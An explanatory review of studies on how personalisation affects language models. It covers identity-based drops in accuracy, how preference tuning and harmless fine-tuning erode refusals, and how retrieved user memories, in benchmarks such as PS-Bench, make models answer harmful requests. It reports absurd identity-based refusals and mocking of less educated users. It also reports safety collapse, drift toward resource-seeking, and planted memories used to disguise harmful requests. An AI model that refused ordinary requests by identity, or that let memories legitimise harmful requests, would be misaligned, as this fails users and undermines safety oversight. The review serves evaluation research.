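PB would be 2 if accuracy were 70% for half the identities and 66% for the other half, and safety were the same for all of them. The large open models in the main comparison, from the Llama and Mixtral families, scored between 1.63 and 4.76. All the models tested are now several generations old.

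Stating any identity for the user lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy but raised GPT-4o's. Across models, they usually refused harmful requests more often when told the user was a minor, and tended to refuse them less often when told the user was non-binary. Some refusals were absurd. Llama-3 8B refused to work out how many votes the loser of a class election got, because the user was a minor, and Llama-2 70B would not tell a Muslim user how male and female catheters differ.

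Part of the spread in scores across identities is noise. With no identity stated, three runs of GPT-3.5 on the general-knowledge questions gave 69.6%, plus or minus 2.4 points, and 19 of the 31 identities fell within that range. Because of this noise, even a model that ignored identity would have a PB above zero. The result was clearer when Vijjini and colleagues told Llama-3.1 8B that it must tailor its answers to the user's background. Its PB rose from 1.98 to 5.59, and its safety score was then 85% for Caucasian users and 62% for Hispanic users.

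As the researchers added more identities to one profile, up to ten, refusals of harmful requests gradually became more common and accuracy gradually fell.

### Education and fluency

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, added short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. On questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers, and the drop was largest for users who were both. Claude refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography, while the other two models refused them no more often than anyone else. When Claude refused less educated users, it was condescending or mocking 44% of the time.

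Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training contributes, because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe. They did not test this. They also concede that the biographies, most of them written by a language model, were caricatures.

Newer work studies how answers vary with the user's writing, without giving the model a biography. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) translated real Chinese requests for help with writing into English at controlled levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. A one-point rise on a four-point fluency scale, such as organisation or vocabulary, was associated with answers that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point quality scale. Models ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models corrected spelling and grammar, but their answers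 copied the weak organisation and thin vocabulary of the request. One of the fluency scales measures how fully a request develops its ideas, so some of the loss in quality may come from requests that contained less information.

### Newer tests of stated identity

In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on questions about other people's emotions, such as how someone will feel about an unexpected promotion. The user's circumstances should not affect the answer, and the researchers removed nine questions where annotators thought they might. Each user profile had an advantaged and a disadvantaged version.

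| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 80% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 85% | 65% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 59% | 66% |

Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, by 1 to 5 points, and one, Qwen2.5 7B, was more accurate for disadvantaged users. The test had 33 questions left, so 5 points is fewer than two questions. Adding any profile often reduced accuracy more than changing the profile from advantaged to disadvantaged did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points when given an advantaged profile and 3 more when given a disadvantaged one.

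Evidence on refusals is mixed. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences about politics, religion, race and gender for a user who described himself as a sales executive. Gemma-3-12B's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when he said he was Black than when he said he was White. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Almost all of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, rather than appeals to a safety policy.

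The gap in access disappears on everyday requests. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction (2026)* reports no refusals for any of eight identity groups asking for career advice, and the answers were similar in length but varied in warmth. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior? (2026)* found no refusals in 450 answers to mental-health questions, but the content of some answers was a problem. For example, when a gay man asked about coping with depression caused by chronic pain, the reply brought in experiences related to his identity that he had not mentioned.

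Personalisation should produce some differences between users, so a test has to separate these from stereotyping. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities (2026)* tested recommendations of places to visit by giving every user profile the same generous budget. The models still sent the highest-income users to places where people spend $13.30 more per transaction than at those suggested to the lowest-income users. Since every user could afford the same places, the gap reflects stereotypes about income in the models' recommendations.

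A system's bias can also depend on how it learns a user's identity. *Safer for Whom? (2026)* cites evidence that names and explicit labels can produce biases that differ in size and even run in opposite directions. A test that states "I am Black" may therefore not show how a system behaves when it picks up the same fact from a name or an old conversation.

### What it costs to even out the answers

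Vijjini and colleagues tested system prompts with an added sentence telling the model not to let identity affect its answers. On Llama-3.1 8B this cut PB from 3.53 to between 1.84 and 2.09, but overall accuracy fell and the spread in safety scores hardly changed. The prompts also made the model worse at using the information it had. Models correctly said who the user was in 92% of checks under the original prompt, but in only 25% under the prompt that reduced PB the most.

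Training gave smaller or less certain gains. Vijjini and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on preference pairs with random identities in the system prompt. This lowered PB from 3.60 to 3.17, but the same tuning without identities lowered it to 3.27. Fang and colleagues tuned two very small models on 500 examples rewarding correct answers that ignored the user's profile. Gemma-2-2B went from a 5.5-point gap favouring advantaged users to a 2.3-point gap favouring disadvantaged users, and its instruction-following score fell from 59.5% to 55.4%.

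## How tuning to preferences can erase safety training

Tuning a model to its users' preferences changes weights set by earlier training, including those that make it refuse harmful requests. Dong and colleagues call the resulting loss of general abilities the personalisation tax, and their abstract reports "up to 20% safety misalignment". In their scores, though, the biggest losses were in a model with no personalisation and in one that failed to learn its users' preferences.

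### Where the 20% comes from

Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and tuned it further on each of their three data sets. They did this for the single model, the user-label model and the separate models for each user. They then tested every version on RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs with known right answers. Most of its safety pairs contain a refusal and a harmful answer. The rest contain a helpful answer and a needless refusal to a request that only sounds dangerous, and the helpful answer is the right choice. Its reasoning pairs contain a correct and a faulty solution to a maths or programming problem.

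| Tuned on | Reward model | Accuracy on users' choices | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | Existing model | 51–65% | 92% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS | Single model | 49% | 70% | 58% |
| P-SOUPS | User label in the prompt | 50% | 70% | 54% |
| P-SOUPS | One model per user | 66% | 82% | 77% |
| Personal-LLM | Single model | 73% | 83% | 75% |
| Personal-LLM | User label in the prompt | 72% | 83% | 75% |
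| Personal-LLM | One model per user | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| TL;DR | Single model | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| TL;DR | User label in the prompt | 66% | 93% | 83% |
| TL;DR | One model per user | 65% | 93% | 84% |

On P-SOUPS, where simulated users have opposing preferences, the single model's error rate on the safety pairs rose from 8% to 30%. The user-label model did equally badly on safety and worse on reasoning, where it lost 30 points. The abstract's 20% presumably rounds the 22-point fall in safety. Dong and colleagues write that this test used a separate model for each user, but in the published scores those models never lost more than 10 points of safety, and on TL;DR they gained one point.

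Personalisation is meant to replace the single model, so the single model's loss of safety cannot be blamed on personalisation. Across the three data sets, separate models scored 5 to 12 points higher on safety than the single model. They were less safe only in comparison with the original model, before it was tuned.

The single model ended at 49% accuracy on P-SOUPS, so it lost 22 points of safety without learning anything useful about its users. Dong and colleagues don't explain the loss, but conflicting data may be responsible. Each preference pair pushes the scores of its two replies apart with strength 1 − σ(d), where d is the chosen reply's current lead. If users agree, d grows, and the push falls from 0.5 at d = 0 to 0.05 at d = 3. If half the users choose the other reply, d stays near zero, and the pairs keep pushing in opposite directions at about 0.5. The scores end up roughly where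 they began, but the pushes may still change the model's weights.

Other explanations remain possible. Dong and colleagues don't say how many pairs or training steps each version had, and more steps could also weaken safety further. Results may also vary widely between runs. On TL;DR, where users mostly agree, the single model scored 6 points lower on safety than the user-label model, although both learned from the same users' choices. A cleaner test would take one user's consistent pairs, swap half of the labels at random and keep everything else the same.

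Conflict cannot explain the whole loss, because each P-SOUPS user is perfectly consistent and the separate models still lost 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning. They also fell from 96% to 76% on RewardBench's chat pairs, where the correct choice is the reply most people would call better. Part of that fall may be intended, since a model tuned for someone who wants short, simple answers should sometimes choose a different reply from most people. This doesn't apply to reasoning, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on the user.

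Dong and colleagues report safety scores for only three methods, and not for the user embedding, which predicted choices best on all three data sets.

### From a wrong ranking to a harmful answer

RewardBench tests how a reward model ranks finished replies. Dong and colleagues did not connect their tuned models to a chatbot, so their scores don't measure how often a chatbot would give harmful answers.

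That rate would depend heavily on β, the weight on the reward score. Suppose a language model refuses a certain harmful request 99% of the time, and a damaged reward model scores the harmful answer 2 points above the refusal. The usual formula multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^(2β), so harmful answers rise from 1% to 7% at β = 1 and to 80% at β = 3. Best-of-N sampling would also raise the rate, because at least one of 16 drafts would be harmful 15% of the time, and the damaged reward model would pick it.

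Rezk and colleagues found that personal reward models often barely changed the text. A reward model with so little influence would do little harm, even if it ranked replies badly.

### Overwritten safety and unsafe tastes

Preference tuning can overwrite a model's safety training even when its users want nothing harmful, because the tuning disturbs weights that refusals depend on. The model can also become unsafe by accurately learning the preferences of a user who prefers harmful replies.

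The P-SOUPS users differ only in the expertise, informativeness and style they want, so the safety losses on that data set are cases of overwriting, though a harmless preference may still have contributed. A model tuned for someone who always prefers the more informative reply could come to rank detailed instructions for a crime above a short refusal, even though that user never chose a harmful reply. Personal-LLM may also include unsafe preferences, because its users are existing reward models and some may penalise harmful replies less than others do. Dong and colleagues report a single safety figure for all eight users' models, so their results can't show whether unsafe preferences contributed.

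Pooling all users' preferences into a single reward model normally suppresses unsafe tastes. Suppose 5% of users prefer a working answer to a harmful request and 95% prefer a refusal. The single model then scores the refusal ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 points higher. A separate model for one of the 5% scores the harmful answer higher, as designed. The single model also fails people with unusual but harmless tastes, because it favours the majority's preference. Any method that serves minority users better will therefore also serve the users who want harmful answers better, unless the developer excludes some preferences from personalisation.

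Overwriting safety training is an accident that better training could in principle prevent without denying users anything they asked for. Users' unsafe preferences, however, become more dangerous as personalisation becomes more accurate. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that toxicity detectors can remove openly harmful examples from training data, but usually miss harmless examples that weaken safety. Screening users' preference pairs would therefore catch some unsafe preferences but do little to prevent overwriting.

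Dong and colleagues' study doesn't test unsafe preferences on their own, but *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026) gives an idea of how much a model can change when it adapts to them. Five open models were given a harmful persona to adopt, and their replies were scored for harmfulness and for faithfulness to the persona. With the persona, Llama 3.1 8B's harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.57 and its faithfulness score from 0.14 to 0.79. Both scores also rose in the other four models. Further training with a preference-based method cut harmfulness to 0.18 but also cut faithfulness to 0.56, so some of the gain in safety came with a looser fit to the persona. The models were given the persona in their input and didn't learn it from anyone's choices. The personas were also harmful by design, so the test doesn't indicate how many real users would push a model this way.

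Harmful material in one subject can also affect a model's behaviour in others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tuned two open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Harmful advice shifted the models towards seeking resources for themselves and complying with harmful requests far more than correct advice did. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked the same as those of a model tuned only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew.

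Kaplan's training data was advice rather than preference pairs, but a user who kept choosing reckless answers would supply similar data. A developer who tested that user's model only with reasoning turned on could miss the damage to its safety training.

### Why harmless tuning weakens refusals

Tuning can erode a model's safety training without any personalisation. According to Kaplan, Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that this can happen even when the tuning data is entirely harmless.

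Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, measured the size of this effect. They used direct preference optimisation to train three 7-billion-parameter chat models, which had no explicit safety training, to be safe. Then they tuned the models on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set. After each stage they sent the models harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. The "natural" columns below show a variant in which the preferred replies were safe, helpful ones that the model itself had written.

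| Model | Standard pairs, after safety training | Standard pairs, after harmless tuning | Natural pairs, after safety training | Natural pairs, after harmless tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.06% | 75% | 0.2% | 71% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 49% | 4% | 46% |
| Alpaca | 66% | 87% | 58% | 84% |

The figures are the share of harmful requests each model answered. Mistral went from answering almost none to answering three-quarters of them, after training that contained nothing harmful. The models were small and their safety training was brief, so the size of the change may differ in commercial assistants.

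Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of safety training to how models learn to refuse. Half of Llama 3 8B's replies to harmful requests began with the same five words, whereas the most common opening among its replies to normal requests appeared in about 1% of them. In a second test, they trained one model to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal and another to answer them with a fixed, unrelated sentence. Both learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps. They conclude that a stock refusal works like an arbitrary string attached to a trigger, which is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. The model has learned what to say when a request looks harmful, with little connection to why the request is harmful.

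If that were the main cause, refusals that discuss the request should survive harmless tuning better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three base models, using answers that explained why each request was harmful. All three ended up safer than the same models trained on stock refusals, but they were also safer before the harmless tuning began. During that tuning, Llama 3 8B's harmful-answer rate rose by 26 points with the explanatory answers and 38 with stock refusals. The rise was almost the same either way for Mistral (60 points against 63) and slightly larger with the explanatory answers for Qwen2.5 (30 against 26). Stock phrasing therefore seems to be one cause among several.

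In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask how harmless tuning can affect the weights that matter for safety. Earlier work found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety behaviour. This suggests that safety depends on a small number of the directions in which the weights can move, so a random update would barely move the weights along them. If 1,000 directions out of 7 billion matter, about one part in 7 million of a random update's squared length lies along them.

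Real updates aren't random, and their direction changes during training. As the weights move, the slope of the loss for the new task changes too, and this can bend the path towards the sensitive directions even if the first step avoided them. Suppose the bend acts like a constant acceleration γ. After training for time t, the weights have moved ½γt² in the sensitive directions. Damage to safety grows with the square of that distance, as ½λ × distance², where λ measures how sharply safety depends on those directions. Putting the two together gives

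damage ≈ λγ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so damage that a test cannot detect after one round of tuning could be serious after two or three. This would matter for a personal copy that a developer keeps updating as the user makes new choices.

Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for early training, and their main analysis assumes that the model starts out optimal at its safety skills. "Damage" here means a fall in the probability that the model gives to ideal replies, which is related to the harmful-answer rate but not identical to it. Springer and colleagues call the fragility of alignment "an intrinsic geometric property" of gradient descent, but their proof applies only when the new task bends the training path towards the sensitive directions, and some tasks may hardly do so. The small changes on TL;DR in Dong and colleagues' test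 are consistent with this.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a few training examples that happen to push against safety are enough to cause the collapse but aren't necessary for it. The popular explanation that these examples are to blame is therefore incomplete, and removing them may not solve the problem. This matches the separate models on P-SOUPS, which lost safety although no user contradicted another in their training data. According to the paper, the tuned model keeps its internal representation of what is unsafe, but changes in its later layers break the link between that representation and a refusal.

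Researchers disagree about whether safety occupies a separate part of the weights. In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) cite some work that finds it concentrated in a small subspace, and other work that finds no clean boundary between updates for safety and updates for ability. If there is no boundary, a developer cannot freeze the safety part and personalise the rest. Seth and colleagues also note that the damage is in the tuned model, so whoever did the tuning is usually best placed to measure it. A service that tunes a copy for each user would therefore need to test the safety of each copy. Seth and colleagues recommend using several benchmarks per test because a single one can mislead.

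### Which training objectives do less damage

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of tuning a model on the same harmless tasks, including school mathematics and legal questions, then tested each model with jailbreak prompts. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the choice of method made little difference to safety. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, the differences were larger, and harmful answers had risen fastest under ordinary supervised tuning and direct preference optimisation.

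A preference pair with two 300-token replies contains about 600 tokens, so the smaller token budget covers roughly 40 to 80 pairs seen once, and the larger one 330 to 670. A typical user's few dozen pairs would stay within the range where the method hardly matters, unless the developer repeats them many times. A shared model that trains on everyone's pairs passes that range almost immediately.

Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that direct preference optimisation does more damage because it depends only on the gap between two replies,

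Δ = ln p(preferred) − ln p(rejected)

where p is the probability that the model gives to a reply. Suppose both replies start at 10%. Training could lower the preferred reply to 1% and the rejected one to 0.05%. The gap would grow from 0 to 3, as the objective requires, while 19 points of probability moved to other replies that nobody had compared. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a term that rewards a high probability for the preferred reply itself, which holds the model in place. A third option penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

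After 800,000 tokens in the mathematics comparison, ORPO had the lowest harmful-answer rate, 8.7%, but solved only 60% of the problems. Inoculation prompting solved 73.5%, with a harmful-answer rate of 9.3%. In this method, the developer adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some training prompts so that the model links the behaviour to the request.

The advantage is less consistent than Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest in their abstract. Averaged over all training budgets and attacks, ORPO did best on mathematics, with 6.8% against 8.5% for supervised tuning. The penalty for drifting did worst on mathematics, at 11.5%, although the researchers write in the abstract that it substantially reduces the problem. On legal questions, all six methods scored within half a percentage point of one another. The researchers also included unsafe replies among the rejected ones for the preference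 methods, so ORPO's results may be partly due to safety data that a set of users' style preferences would lack.

They found a clearer difference in a test of the Dark Triad, the personality traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Models tuned on correct answers to mathematics problems agreed more often with statements expressing these traits, but only after at least 400,000 tokens, and not under ORPO or the drift penalty. These models changed little on standard tests of toxicity and truthfulness, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change.

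### When people rate safety itself

The harmless data discussed so far had nothing to do with safety. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned models on people's judgements of toxicity and concluded that including diverse views makes models safer. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings. The researchers then tuned seven open models on these ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' replies from 0 to 1.

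Raters disagreed about 85% of the replies. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of turning those disagreements into training data for a single model.

| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote for each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater's judgement, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

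Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking the majority vote (reductions of 0.242 and 0.158). Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement among raters carries information about safety, and that discarding it makes models less safe. The result concerns one model for everyone, so it supports better pooling of ratings but isn't direct evidence about giving each user their own model.

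Two features of the design make the 53% look larger than it is. First, keeping every rating gives about three times as many training examples as taking one verdict per reply. Second, the majority vote was a weak baseline, because each reply had only about three raters using a five-point scale. When all three picked different points, Ali and colleagues broke the tie at random, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than using one random rater. Averaging the ratings gives the same number of examples as majority voting but did almost as well as keeping every rating. The benefit seems to come from knowing how toxic people found a reply, and averaging preserves most of that information.

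In their other experiment, which is closer to personalisation, Ali and colleagues tuned separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving the same reply a higher toxicity rating, and models tuned on men's ratings produced replies scoring 0.035 higher on toxicity than those tuned on women's. On emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'.

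The gap between women's and men's models is a mild example of a model learning its raters' tolerance for harm. It is small next to the 0.24 achieved by tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings, but a model for one person could differ by much more. Agreement within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Other members' ratings therefore still outweigh those of a group's most tolerant members, while a personal model has no other raters to offset its user's tolerance.

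These results are compatible with the losses that Dong and colleagues measured, because the two experiments started with different kinds of model. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already ranked 92% of safety pairs correctly and tuned it on preferences about other things. Ali and colleagues chose models that other developers had stripped of their refusals or trained without them, so there was no safety training to overwrite. For such models, tuning on emotional awareness alone cut toxicity by about 0.15. General knowledge scores mostly stayed within 3 points of where they started, so the loss of other abilities was small.

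The experiment does not show how the same ratings would affect an assistant whose refusals still work. Ali and colleagues scored tone and emotional awareness but did not measure how often the model answered harmful requests, and a model can become politer while answering more of them.

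## How knowing the user can make harmful requests look legitimate

Unlike tuning, putting personal context in the prompt adapts a model to its user without changing its weights or the safety training stored in them. But the model's response then depends on facts about the user as well as the request, and those facts can make a harmful request look harmless.

### How memories reach the prompt

Assistants build up personal context from earlier conversations. ChatGPT has had memory since April 2024. At first it mostly saved what users asked it to remember, but since 2025, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also compiled memories from past chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail as other sources of personal context.

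Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the procedure that most published memory systems share:

1. The system extracts facts about the user from each conversation and saves them as short texts.
2. An embedding model turns each saved text m into a list of numbers, v_m. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When the user sends a new request, the same model turns it into a list q.
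4. The system scores every memory by its similarity to the request and picks the k memories with the highest scores.
5. It adds the text of those memories to the prompt, and the language model answers.

The score in step 4 is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

S(q, v_m) = (q · v_m) / (|q| |v_m|)

Suppose a user asks how to get through a tiring afternoon. Suppose also that each list has only two numbers instead of the usual several hundred. The request's list is (0.6, 0.8). A memory that the user avoids coffee, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.96. A memory about long working hours, at (0, 1), scores 0.8, and one about the user's dogs, at (1, 0), scores 0.6. If k is 2, the model receives the two highest-scoring memories and can suggest tea instead of coffee.

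The score measures how close two texts are in subject, not whether a memory should influence the answer. The system also returns its k best matches even when none is relevant to the request. Language models often use memories they should ignore. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models memories from one part of a user's life that should have stayed out of an answer about another, and the median failure rate was 53%.

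### The PS-Bench experiment

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truthful, harmless memories make models more likely to answer harmful requests. Its benchmark, PS-Bench, combines ten simulated users with 750 requests, most of them from five existing safety tests. The requests cover hate speech, self-harm, medical, financial, abuse, unethical behaviour, sexual content and privacy. The users come from LoCoMo, a collection of long invented dialogues about hobbies, work and plans.

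Five memory systems (LDAgent, A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and MemU) each processed the dialogues differently. For each harmful request, the system retrieved three memories, and the language model answered with them in its prompt. Each model also answered the same requests under the same instructions, but without information about the user. A classifier marked an answer as harmful if it accepted the request's premise uncritically and gave details that could help someone cause harm.

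The harmful-answer rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The ranges below give the lowest and highest rates across the memory systems.

| Language model | No memory | With memory | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% | 10–15 | 69–102% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% | 4–7 | 16–28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% | 8–13 | 69–112% |
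| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% | 5–14 | 62–158% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% | 12–22 | 138–244% |

The abstract reports that personalisation raised the rate by 15.8% to 243.7% in relative terms. The smallest increase was for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, from 23.1% to 26.8%, or 3.7 percentage points. The largest was for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent, where the rate more than tripled from 9.0% to 30.9%.

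GPT-4o-mini started with the highest rate of answering harmful requests, so its small relative rise doesn't make it the safest model. Without memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered far fewer harmful requests than GPT-4o-mini, but with memory the two models' ranges overlap. Chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest rise. The no-memory rates appear to come from one answer to each of the 750 requests, which would give GPT-4o-mini's rate a standard error of about 1.5 points.

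Memory affected some categories of harmful request much more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 1% of self-harm requests without memory and 20% to 40% with it. GPT-4o answered 5% of financial requests without memory and 20% to 26% with it. GPT-4o-mini already answered 52% of abuse requests without memory, and adding memory hardly changed that.

The privacy category is the most doubtful. Its requests are for personal details, which may be harmless to reveal when the user is asking for their own. Few histories contained such details at first, and after Guo and colleagues added invented ones, GPT-4o's rate with A-Mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%. The main result doesn't depend on this category, since GPT-4o's average still rises from 16.0% to between 27.0% and 32.3% without it.

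### Intent legitimation

Guo and colleagues use the term "intent legitimation" for cases where a harmless memory leads the model to infer a harmless purpose for a harmful request, which then looks justified by the user's circumstances. In one of their examples, memories of hiking led an assistant to treat a dangerous request about fire as a question about campfires. This differs from a jailbreak because nobody wrote a trick prompt or planted false information.

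Using what one knows about a person to guess their purpose isn't always a mistake. Suppose 20% of the people who send some ambiguous request have an innocent reason, and a memory of a related hobby turns up for half of them but for only a tenth of the others. Among users with that memory, the share with an innocent reason is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 56%

A careful human adviser would also consider a user's hobby when judging why they asked for something. Inferring a legitimate reason from it is a mistake if the answer would be dangerous whoever received it, or if the memory only shares a subject with the request. In the main test, Guo and colleagues gave every user's assistant the same requests, so the memories were rarely evidence of a real reason for asking.

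To test the explanation, the researchers wrote 50 extra harmless conversations on five themes: irritability, depression, disease, lack of money and loneliness. They added each theme to the histories of the two users it suited best. The harmful-answer rate rose mainly where the theme matched the category of the request, and stayed level or fell in other categories. If any extra personal text weakened refusals, the rate should have risen in every category.

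This is the best evidence for intent legitimation, but Guo and colleagues measured the change against answers given with no memory, rather than answers given with the same users' memories before the additions. Because they chose users to suit each theme, part of the match may come from what was already in those users' histories.

Their averages before and after the additions, for three models and two memory systems, give mixed support. The rate for self-harm requests rose by 1 to 3 points in all six combinations, as expected from the depression theme. The rate for financial requests fell in five of the six, despite the theme of money trouble. If these averages cover all ten users, an effect on two of them would change the averages only slightly, but it should still raise them.

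Guo and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They found the direction that best separated the activations for known harmful requests from those for ordinary ones. Along this direction, PS-Bench requests lay near the harmful end on their own and shifted towards the harmless end when the prompt included memories from A-Mem. This fits the explanation, but three harmless memories make the prompt mostly harmless text, which might cause the shift whatever the memories are about. A control with unrelated text of the same length would help to settle this.

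The rate also rose with the number of memories, although Guo and colleagues attribute the effect to matching themes rather than to the amount of memory. With GPT-4o-mini and LDAgent, it was 25.1% with one memory, 28.1% with three, 30.2% with five and 31.2% with ten. It also rose steadily with MemOS. The two explanations are compatible, since a larger sample of memories is more likely to include one that matches the request. Warning the model not to treat memories as a justification lowered the rate, but the warning also included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so this result can't isolate the cause.

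### Which memory systems and users fared worst

Averaged over the five models, the harmful-answer rate was 13.4% without memory, 21.8% with Mem0 and between 25.0% and 26.4% with the other four memory systems. Guo and colleagues suggest that Mem0 raised the rate less because it stores abstract facts, whereas A-Mem and MemOS keep detailed records of episodes. Of the memory systems, Mem0 had the lowest rate for every model except GPT-4o, for which A-Mem had the lowest. The highest rate came from MemU for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, A-Mem for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, and LDAgent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

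Mem0's advantage probably doesn't come from poor recall. Zhang and colleagues tested memory systems on questions about the LoCoMo dialogues, using GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 scored 42.9, compared with 37.8 for A-Mem and 45.4 for MemOS.

Adding a written profile of the user's personality to the retrieved memories made matters worse. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 28.1% to 33.6% for LDAgent and from 28.7% to 35.4% for MemOS. With MemOS, the rate for self-harm requests rose from 21.8% to 33.0%.

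Guo and colleagues had a language model write about 200 requests for each user, hiding a harmful purpose in something that fitted the user's life. Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of these requests without memory and 25.4% with it, averaged over three memory systems. This 14-point rise was larger than the 11-point rise on the general requests. For GPT-4o-mini, the rise was no larger on the tailored requests (5 points) than on the general ones (6 points).

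With Qwen3-235B, the rate rose most for Deborah, a character who has lost close relatives and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support, from 15.8% to 37.1%. Evan, who mostly talks about his daily routine, had the lowest rate with memory, at 13.9%, up from 6.6%. Guo and colleagues conclude that emotionally dependent users are more exposed.

The results for GPT-4o-mini support this less well. The rate rose most for another character, Joanna, from 34.2% to 46.5%. Deborah's rose from 43.4% to 50.7%, and Evan's stayed at 19.8%. The requests also differed between users, which is probably why GPT-4o-mini answered more than twice as many of Deborah's as of Evan's even without memory. The results show that the risk varies between users, but ten invented characters are too few to establish which traits raise it.

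### How far the results apply to real assistants

The users' histories are synthetic, but real memories do contain the kind of material that PS-Bench added, such as illness and low mood. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 regular ChatGPT users who had donated their data. About 52% of the entries held psychological information, such as a user's emotions or wishes, and 35% of the users had health information in memory. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request.

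The severity of the harm is harder to judge. Some PS-Bench requests are milder than their category names suggest. For example, a rude question about a politician counts as hate speech. Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of one user's memories on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The rate there started much lower and rose about fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.8%.

People agreed with the classifier on 96.3% of the 160 answers they checked. An error rate of about 4% is as large as the smallest rise in the main table, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, but well below most of the others.

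Each test also consisted of a single request, so it could not show how the risk develops over time. Guo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a feedback loop in which the assistant answers a harmful request, saves the exchange as a memory and later retrieves it as a precedent. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested something similar over three rounds, with misleading memories in place of truthful ones. The average harmful rate was 76%, 75% and 80% in successive rounds, with no clear trend. When the simulated user gave biased feedback, it rose from 72% to 85% and then 88%. So a loop is plausible, but in that test misleading memories alone did not produce a clear rise.

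### Tests on later models

Newer models have replaced all five that Guo and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues ran PS-Bench on some later models, with A-Mem, Mem0, MemOS and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

| Language model | No memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 16.8–29.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 11.2–14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0% | 8.3–11.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 17.5–22.0% |

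On these figures, models that refused nearly all harmful requests without memory answered roughly a tenth to a fifth of them with it. But caution is warranted because Zhang and colleagues used a different classifier and describe the memories as planted by a malicious user to make a later request look innocent.

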